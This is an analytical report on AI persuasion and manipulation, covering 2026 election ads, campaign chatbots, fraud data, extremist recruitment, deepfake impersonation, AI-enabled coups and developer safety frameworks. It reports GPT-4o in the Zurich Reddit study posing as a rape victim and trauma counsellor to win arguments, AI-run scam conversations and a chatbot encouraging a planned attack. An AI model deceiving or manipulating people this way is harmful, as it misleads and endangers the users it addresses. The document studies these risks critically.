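American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck also reports that groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads.

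The true total was probably higher. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports at least 164 AI-made ads found by early September through news reports, disclaimers and the researchers' own monitoring, and calls this count an underestimate. Many ads would be easy to miss. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material.

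Republicans did badly in the elections. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the party's strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertising. James Talarico, the Texas Democrat accused of misconduct in the false October video, won his Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

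Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that effective AI advertising should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls would have partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence that the advertisements failed. Republicans embraced AI while Democrats mostly held back, as the title of Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) suggests, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effect of being a Republican in a bad year for the party. Republican candidates might have lost by more without the ads, and Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. Polls also miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point shift caused by the ads. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show its ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

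A Republican victory would have been equally poor evidence that the ads worked. AI-made ads also reach viewers the same way as other ads, so we can learn little from their success or failure about chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

The spending still provides a rough check on the recalculated advertising costs. At $7 per persuaded voter, $187 million would have bought about 26 million votes, which is not believable. Repeated advertising to the same people must have diminishing effects, and changing someone's vote is probably harder than changing their view of college tuition. So $7 is much too low for a national election, but this doesn't make chatbots cheaper by comparison, because the same problems would affect them.

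Campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is closer to the laboratory experiments. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that he used it to help voters feel someone was listening. The chatbots record what voters care about, and some also try to change their minds.

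Most voters ignore campaign texts. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells the texting service, estimated that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign where only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

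If each of 25,000 conversations had the full 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, Vector's texts would have won about 1,250 votes. If only 14% of that effect remained, they would have won 175. Both figures are hypothetical, because the published numbers only count replies. Researchers also can't assume that people who reply would respond like participants in an experiment, because some will already support the candidate and others may just enjoy arguing.

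Santalucia said that some people talk to the firm's chatbots for hours. Getting those few to listen isn't a problem, but a campaign can't choose who they are. They may not live in a competitive district or be undecided about how to vote.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paid volunteers by experimenting on people who didn't know they were taking part. They had GPT-4o write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in a similar comparison, but it had paid contractors to rate the arguments and hadn't measured whether the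 arguments changed anyone's mind.

To win these arguments, the AI invented personal histories, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people who replied had not consented to the experiment and couldn't withdraw from it. Some may have taken advice from the false counsellor or told the supposed rape victim about their own experiences. The researchers manipulated strangers to study manipulation, and no finding about persuasion could justify that. They abandoned the study after a backlash.

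Linch, who wrote the article for the research organisation Forethought, also thinks the experiment was unethical, but argues that this makes it a more realistic test, because people who use AI to do harm won't ask for consent or avoid lying. Linch's argument is a fair point about the second of Zaller's steps, since the forum's users weren't paid or warned, and the AI still did better than almost all of its human competitors.

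The experiment provides much less evidence about the first step, getting people to listen. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want others to argue with them, so the AI had a willing audience. A high ranking also doesn't mean the AI persuaded most of the people it answered. If the typical commenter rarely changes anyone's mind, an account could reach the 98th percentile and still fail to persuade most people.

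The result also can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from its lies. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from having a chatbot claim to be human, but claiming to have survived a rape is very different. When someone seems to speak from personal experience, readers may accept claims they would otherwise question, and they may hesitate to argue back.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

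Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part of influencing people, that getting their attention is difficult, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and tend to trust the AI by default, whereas a political canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door.

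Linch more tentatively places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the average person and that of the average professional persuader. He ranks it lower than the experiments alone would suggest because its visible impact on the world has been small. He counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, so on his view AI's failure to find an audience is a weakness in its abilities that later models might overcome.

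If Simon is right that attention is a separate obstacle, better arguments won't be enough. People have limited time, and campaigns that all adopt AI will compete for it. A model twice as good at getting noticed would give the first campaign to use it an advantage, but much of that advantage could disappear once rivals had the same model.

The experiments support a weaker version of the sceptics' argument. Chen and colleagues had to pay far more to start a conversation than to generate one, and Velez and colleagues found it hard to bring up a political subject naturally. The slanted assistant had only a small effect, even on people who received its arguments. A campaign has to get people to engage with an argument at some length, because brief exposure may have very little effect.

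Some of the sceptics' other evidence is weaker. Tadepalli relies on the low Breakout Scale ratings in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, but Dark Clark has since rated much higher. He also doubts that the hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but nobody has measured their effect.

The argument also applies mainly to politics, Tadepalli's stated subject. A fraudster needs far fewer people, and one who takes $5,000 from each victim could spend $500 finding and persuading that person. The costs that make chatbots look like a poor way to win votes would still leave the fraudster with a large profit.

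### Small shifts and willing audiences

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If an assistant used by a million voters in one state moved 1% of them from "no" to "yes" in a referendum, those 10,000 people would change the margin by 20,000 votes, enough to reverse a very close result. Nobody has shown that a real assistant could do this. The true effect may be zero, and the 1-point estimate comes from an imaginary vote on an unfamiliar issue. But one change to a popular chatbot's instructions could reach a million people, while Chen and colleagues' method would require paying for each conversation separately.

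Some voters already ask chatbots for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes people using them as nonpartisan researchers, including a case in which Claude recommended voting for Karen Bass, the incumbent mayor of Los Angeles. Outsiders can try to influence such answers without controlling the chatbot. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* covers a study that advised campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online, since chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips. That advice is legitimate, but a dishonest campaign could post false claims for chatbots to pick up, much as the false accusation against Talarico ended up in their answers.

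This audience still accounts for a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a billion conversations would still include about 100,000 such requests. Someone who asks how to vote also gives the chatbot the kind of opening that the slanted assistant rarely got.

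### Companions and unseen campaigns

Companion chatbots might solve the attention problem in another way, because their users come back unprompted. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them, but note that keeping people engaged for so long would also be expensive.

The eight-week experiment offers little support for this idea. Its weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved more than others (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

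A trip-planning assistant is a poor substitute for an artificial friend, however. Users tell companions about their fears and families, which could provide many more openings. Someone attached to a companion may also be slower to leave when it starts to sound biased. But they might resent politics in a conversation they sought for comfort. Researchers would need to test this on people with established attachments, which would be hard to do without repeating the ethical failure in Zurich.

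The last reply to the sceptics is that successful covert campaigns may go undetected, since careless operators are the most likely to get caught. This is possible, but it isn't evidence that such campaigns exist, because we would see the same thing if there were none. Undetected success is also more plausible for small effects than for large ones, since a large unexplained swing in opinion would probably attract attention.

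Velez and colleagues suggest looking for slanted chatbots by regularly asking them the same questions and watching for changes, since any slant has to appear in the answers. This could work for a public chatbot that gives everyone similar answers. It would be much harder with one that argued against each user's own views, as theirs did, because a test account would have to reveal a political opinion before the slant appeared. It wouldn't work for false personas in private messages, because an auditor would first have to find them.

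## The harms that arguments about weaponised AI predict

A campaign can change people's minds without doing much damage, depending on what they do next. But manipulation may wrong people even if it leads to no further harm. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, which is damage to someone's ability to reason and decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which is harm that follows from the new belief or action, such as lost savings or an injury.

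On this view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still have harmful results. An AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. The Zurich experiment on Reddit was closer to the opposite case, because the AI deceived the forum's users whether or not their opinions got worse.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Process harm is difficult to weigh, though. If a million people scroll past a frightening lie without believing it, the lie has hardly interfered with anyone's reasoning, so it would be odd to count them all as victims.

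The paper also lists eight types of harm, with examples of each:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Economic | Personalised scams cost many people their pensions |
| Physical | A user comes to hate a rival group and attacks its members |
| Environmental | A farmer follows an AI's advice to use an unsafe pesticide |
| Psychological | A chatbot unintentionally discourages a struggling user from seeking professional help |
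| Sociocultural | Users come to believe lies about other groups |
| Political | An autocrat's chatbot answers questions about his policies with misleading statistics |
| Privacy | A user gives away passwords |
| Autonomy | A user relies on AI for important choices and loses the habit of making them |

Arguments about weaponised AI mostly concern six outcomes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. This list covers what could happen and does not indicate how often it does.

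### Fraud and extortion

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, separately received reports of $15.9 billion in losses, up from $12.5 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. According to FTC data, $3.5 billion of this went to scammers who pretended to be a bank, a business or some other trusted party. Some victims probably reported to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count their losses twice.

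Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans the most, at $7.2 billion in the FBI's figures. The scammer makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a private messaging service. A victim who comes to trust the scammer puts money into a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each looking different to the person receiving it.

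The 2025 report records 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. They make up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The shares in the table are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
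| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All crimes | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share could be higher, because many victims can't tell that AI wrote the messages or cloned the voice. The FBI takes this view of investment fraud. But AI didn't cause all of the $893 million in losses, since some of these scams would have worked without it. The FBI counts complaints "reporting AI-related information", which might include schemes that only claimed to use AI to pick investments.

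AI also can't explain most of the growth in reported fraud. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

Estimates that adjust for unreported fraud are much larger, but they add little evidence about AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled losses at $6.3 billion. Its total and AI-enabled figures are both about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still about 4%. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an FTC estimate of $196 billion for a single year and a belief among law enforcement agencies that only 2% to 6.7%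 of victims report their losses. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate of $442 billion for the whole world. The FTC estimate is 44% of that total, which seems implausibly high for one country, so at least one of the two estimates is probably far off.

INTERPOL (2026) reported in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found the same ratio, but for revenue rather than profit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, scam operations with payment links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Large gangs are more likely to buy AI tools, so the gap may be due more to which gangs buy the tools than to how much the tools help them.

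An experiment on romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship before proposing an investment, is better evidence that AI could make a difference. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with 145 people from inside scam compounds and an experiment in which participants chatted over an extended period with either an AI agent or a human operator. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did a task at its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. Doing a task for a chat partner is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings, but the first stages of the scam are meant to build this kind of trust.

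INTERPOL finds that scam centres have spread around the world and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficking victims working under duress. If AI were already much better than people at scamming, the gangs running these centres should need fewer workers. Perhaps the gangs have been slow to adopt AI, or forced labour is so cheap that they have little reason to. They may also need people for video calls and for moving money.

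The financial totals leave out the fear and shame that extortion causes. In sextortion, criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025. People under 20 made 11,316 of these reports, with losses averaging about $115. INTERPOL reports that criminals now build sextortion into romance and investment scams, often with scripts and AI-generated content. Criminals could also use an image generator instead of obtaining a real picture, though nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

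### Elections and public policy

To change the outcome of an election, a campaign has to reach voters and change how or whether enough of them vote, in the right places and before the effect fades. Conversations with AI have moved candidate preferences by 2 to 3 points in experiments, but the evidence from everyday chatbot use and the 2026 midterms is much weaker. No published study shows that AI-enabled manipulation has changed who won an election.

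Simon and Tadepalli are sceptical because the hardest part is getting enough voters to engage. Schroeder and colleagues are more worried because they expect swarms of false personas to find an audience inside real communities. El-Sayed and colleagues offer support for both sides, arguing that core political beliefs may be particularly hard to change by manipulation, but that changing them may do more harm than changing other beliefs.

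Influencing policy can require persuading fewer people, because a legislator may respond to what voters seem to want, and an operator can imitate public opinion without changing it. In a field experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The legislators answered the students' letters more often, but by less than two percentage points. The experiment measured only replies and did not test whether the letters changed any legislator's position. A flood of AI-written letters could also lead offices to ignore all letters, including those from real constituents.

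### Recruitment to violence

Terrorist recruiters can succeed with response rates that would be useless to a political party. If propaganda reaches ten million people and one in a million carries out an attack, there are ten attacks.

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes how people are typically drawn into extremism online. They first see borderline content, such as hateful memes, on a mainstream platform. Those who show interest may move on to private groups that share explicit terrorist material, and a few go on to violence. In 2025, extremists used AI to make propaganda images, audio and video, and used chatbots to support recruitment. Much of the AI-generated material was hateful but legal, because developers train most AI tools not to produce illegal content. This training may be only a small obstacle to recruitment, which typically starts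 with borderline content.

The United Nations has become more worried about terrorist propaganda. In September 2026, the secretariat of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee published a report on the subject. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), the report finds that propaganda now shapes how groups recruit, raise money and govern territory. It lists AI and the use of gaming platforms among several emerging trends. Some groups design their own shooting games or modify existing ones, and they increasingly target children and young people.

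Natalia Gherman, who heads the secretariat, told the Security Council that advances in AI are increasing the "speed, scale, and precision" of online recruitment, according to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026). Another UN counter-terrorism official had given a similar warning in February (UN News, 2026). Both officials have access to a lot of intelligence, but neither warning includes a count of the people AI has helped to recruit.

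Figures on attacks can't show whether there has been a wave of AI-assisted recruitment. Europol recorded 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in the EU in 2025, down from 58 the year before, while arrests rose from 449 to 486. But the number of jihadist attacks stayed at 24, and the number completed rose from six to nine. With so few attacks, chance could produce changes of this size, and better policing could both raise arrests and prevent attacks.

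The weakest step in the argument is from belief to violence, since almost everyone who sees extremist propaganda, and even most people who agree with it, will never attack anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2023 British court case about a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The court heard that a chatbot had encouraged him. No recruiter was behind the chatbot. The case suggests that a conversation can strengthen a violent intention, but it doesn't show that a conversation can create one.

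*Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore et al., 2026) argues that AI could expose many more people to propaganda and shorten the time between radicalisation and action. Recent attacks make this plausible. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025, nine of them with bladed weapons. Someone who acts alone with a knife doesn't need a group to supply training or money, so online encouragement may be enough.

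### Pressure on officials, engineers and other selected people

Some manipulators need to influence only one person, if that person can approve a payment, reveal a secret or give access to an important system. They study the target, then impersonate someone the target trusts, befriend the target or threaten them.

The best-measured version is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier and ask an employee to send money. Only 135 of the complaints about it to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, but the average loss in those was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of this kind. In a much larger case in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

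Officials face similar attempts. In 2025, the FBI publicly warned about messages from people posing as senior US officials. That summer, an impostor who used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

The most worrying case involving an engineer has no known connection to AI. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems use, largely on his own. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, apparently fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a back door that could have given its creator access to a vast number of servers. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance, before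 it had spread widely, while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long.

AI is more likely to increase the number of people worth targeting than to make operations like Jia Tan possible. A language model could sustain all of those personas, but whoever was behind Jia Tan managed without one, and a government that wants access to a particular engineer can already assign a skilled officer to the job. If careful manipulation costs $1 per person instead of $1,000, an attacker who might have tried only the chief executive can try everyone with a password.

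The target's institution is the main obstacle for an attacker. A deceived employee can't send $25 million if a colleague must first confirm the request by calling a known number. XZ Utils was vulnerable partly because it depended so heavily on one overworked volunteer.

### The same response rate with three different aims

Suppose an operator can contact 100,000 people, and one in 5,000 does what the operator wants. That means 20 people respond.

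A fraudster who takes $5,000 from each of 20 victims takes in $100,000. At 5 cents per contact, roughly what AI-written phishing emails cost to write and send, a campaign of 100,000 contacts costs $5,000.

In an election, 20 voters who switch sides change the margin by 40 votes. To overturn a lead of 10,000, the operator needs just over 5,000 people to switch. That would take 25 million contacts at the same response rate, or a response rate 250 times as high (5%) among the original 100,000.

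Now suppose the operator wants access to a system that only 20 officials control. With a success rate of one in 5,000, the chance that at least one official gives in is about 0.4%, and the operator has nobody else to contact. If better research and more convincing messages raise the success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 64%. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, the first official to notice would probably warn the others.)

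Cheaper messages therefore help fraudsters most. They do almost nothing for someone targeting officials, who needs a more convincing approach, and an election campaign still has to find its audience however cheap its messages are.

### Shared trust and the liar's dividend

The existence of AI fakes can also mislead people who never see one. Once people know that software can produce a convincing recording of anyone, a politician caught on a genuine recording can say it is fabricated. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. The liar doesn't need to use AI, and public warnings about deepfakes may make the excuse more believable.

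The best test of this idea is *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), in which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Calling the story fake won back more support than apologising or saying nothing. This worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

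These results support the narrow claim that false denials can protect individual politicians. They weaken the broader claim that such denials make people distrust everything, because the experiments found no sign of this. Denials of written stories are also much older than AI. AI would matter most if it made people doubt video, but the dividend for video was small. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so the same experiment might now give a different result.

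Extra doubt can help protect people from fakes, but only if they direct it at the right videos, because most of what they see is still real. If someone watches 100 news videos, 5 of which are fake, and rejects a fifth of them at random, they will on average avoid one fake and disbelieve 19 true reports. People may struggle to direct their doubt well, since participants in the persuasion experiments were very bad at noticing when an AI made false claims.

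The broader argument is weakest in its claim that isolated doubts lead to a general loss of trust. Trust in the press and in governments falls for many reasons, including real scandals, and researchers have no good way to separate the effect of AI from the others.

### Taking or keeping political power

The gravest predictions concern leaders who use AI to take power or to make themselves impossible to remove. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which an autocrat trains a chatbot to deflect questions about his rule. Citizens who rely on that chatbot may not learn how badly the government is performing or how many other people are unhappy with it. They are then less likely to protest, and the ruler faces less pressure to give up power.

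Unlike most of the operators discussed so far, rulers like this don't have to compete for attention. A government can block foreign chatbots, require the use of its own and silence journalists who contradict it. Rulers also have an easier task, since they may only need people to stay passive, not to change their minds.

Rulers could already afford to do much of this before AI. In a 2017 study, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly cheerful ones that distracted people and avoided arguments. At Musser's average of 44 cents per post, that would cost about $197 million, a small sum for a large state. Cheaper writing would save such a government money without giving it much new power. A chatbot that millions of people consult every day might be more useful to it. The slanted assistant in Velez and colleagues'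 experiment had little effect, but its users could still read whatever they liked elsewhere.

Manipulation is an even smaller part of the case that AI could help someone seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace many of those people. They treat persuasion as one of several useful abilities, along with weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. If they are right, stopping manipulation would not remove the danger, because a leader with an obedient automated army would have less need to persuade anyone.

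Nobody has documented a case in which AI-enabled manipulation brought a leader to power or kept one there. No evidence shows that the Iranian and Central African operations that used Claude made either government more secure. Such evidence is lacking partly because propaganda, fear, money and the loyalty of the army may all help an autocrat survive, and their effects are hard to separate.

### Ranking the harms

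The table ranks the six harms by how strong the evidence is that AI manipulation already contributes to them, and by how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. In both columns, 1 is the highest rank. The rankings are judgements, and the middle ones are especially open to dispute.

| Harm | Strength of evidence | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and extortion | 1 | 6 |
| Pressure on selected people | 2 | 2 |
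| Elections and policy | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of shared trust | 4 | 5 |
| Recruitment to violence | 5 | 4 |
| Taking or keeping power | 6 | 1 |

Fraud is better documented than entrenched political power but less severe. It has identifiable victims and official loss figures, but even very large losses usually leave a society able to catch criminals and change its laws. A ruler who can no longer be removed could take away that ability, perhaps for generations, though nobody has shown that AI manipulation would make such rule possible.

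Pressure on selected people ranks second in both columns. Criminals have already used deepfakes to steal millions from companies, and the back door in XZ Utils shows how much damage manipulating one engineer could cause. The evidence is weaker for AI-assisted pressure on officials, where the known attempts mostly failed.

Elections rank above recruitment in the second column because a national government's decisions on war or public health can affect more lives than most terrorist attacks. Someone who expects another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people and led to two wars, could reasonably rank recruitment above elections. Loss of trust ranks low because it causes harm mostly by making other problems harder to solve.

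The second column does not account for probability. Fraud ranks last in it, but people lose billions of dollars to fraud every year. If a catastrophe ranked above it never happens, AI's contribution to fraud could turn out to be the greater harm over a decade.

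## How developers and laws restrain manipulation

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. They wrote these frameworks mainly to prevent catastrophes. Manipulation is hard to fit into them because its best-documented harm is fraud, and there is the least evidence for the most catastrophic harms it could cause. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each handled this differently.

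### The developers' frameworks

Of the three, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation in its main framework. The company introduced it in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and still labels it "exploratory" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model crosses the threshold if it can use its interactions with people to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this ability is likely to add to harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

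The company sets an alert level below the threshold to give itself time to prepare. If a model crosses the threshold, staff must develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept that argument before the company releases the model to outsiders. The safeguards might include extra safety training, monitoring or identity checks.

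Google DeepMind also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it recommends much stronger protection for a model that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend against it.

Two features make the threshold weaker than it looks. First, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that other public models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards. This applies to all its misuse thresholds but matters more for persuasion, where a small open-weight model has already matched GPT-4o. Second, the April version added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, and these cover weapons and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) but not manipulation. A model that only made fraud somewhat worse would therefore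 come under Google's ordinary safety rules.

OpenAI went in the other direction. OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. At that time the company said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued in April 2025, removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

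- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

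OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but not which ones it fails. The harm may not be severe enough. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $20.9 billion, far below the threshold of hundreds of billions, and a stolen election would count only if it led to deaths or economic damage on that scale. The harm may also be neither new, since propagandists and swindlers were at work well before 2021, nor irremediable, since most of the attitude shifts in experiments fade within a month. The exclusion is harder to defend for a ruler who uses AI to become impossible to remove, because that harm would be irremediable almost by definition, though nobody has shown that AI manipulation could achieve this.

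OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures in place of a threshold: the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its investigations have produced much of what the public knows about AI influence operations. But rules on use can be enforced only after someone breaks them, and under this framework no persuasion test result can delay a release.

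Anthropic's voluntary policy has never had a threshold for manipulation. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A footnote in the May 2025 version acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left the capability out because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". Anthropic now says more generally that the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and research on social effects deal with other concerns. The policy is still relevant to manipulation by the model itself, because a developer trying to show that a system is safe to rely on in high-stakes settings would probably need evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive or manipulate its users.

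Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. On its transparency page, Anthropic lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses under that framework, along with hacking, weapons and loss of control.

Suppose a new model shifted attitudes by 25 points in tests, about twice as much as the AI that beat champion debaters. Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the model had reached the company's threshold and, if so, could not release it without an approved safety case. Anthropic would have to consider the result under its compliance framework. OpenAI's framework would not require any action, although the company could still tighten its usage rules.

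### Why a threshold is hard to set

If a developer sets a warning threshold so low that most models cross it, the threshold gives little help in deciding which models to hold back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes tests of 18 Chinese, American and European models against "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and "red lines", which call for a halt. No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

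Part of the difficulty is that the result depends on the audience. Code that breaks into a test server should also work on other servers running the same software, but an argument that works on one person may fail on the next. In Google DeepMind's study, the results varied with the subject and the country. The company's threshold reflects this by referring to "identified high stakes contexts". Someone has to choose those contexts, and a model that seems harmless in them may still be dangerous in one that nobody tested.

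Harmless and harmful persuasion also use the same skill. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent inconveniences very few honest users, but a model that couldn't persuade would be useless for writing a charity appeal or arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory. The two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in tests as well. Akbulut and colleagues called their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because they could not tell how much of the change came from manipulation. The Shanghai researchers counted any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so an honest and well-informed model could get a worrying score.

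Researchers cannot ethically test the most harmful kinds of manipulation. Hacking can be tested on a dummy network, but testing whether a model can manipulate a lonely person out of their savings would put a real person at risk. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they risked only small sums and treated the results as a possible sign of larger dangers. They had hoped that counting manipulative techniques in a model's replies could be a safer substitute for measuring the effect on people, but how often the model used such techniques did not reliably predict whether it changed people's minds.

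Current models arguably meet the first half of Google DeepMind's definition, since they can shift opinions by 13 points and increase donations. The second half, severe harm, depends on how many people a campaign reaches and how long the effect lasts, and no test before release can measure either. A numerical limit, such as 15 points, would be easy to apply but arbitrary, because a 15-point shift among paid volunteers that fades within weeks may matter much less than a lasting 1-point shift across a whole electorate. Combining test scores with evidence of actual misuse would make more sense, and Google DeepMind's framework allows for this through monitoring after release.

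### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 bans selling, supplying or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques are intended to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

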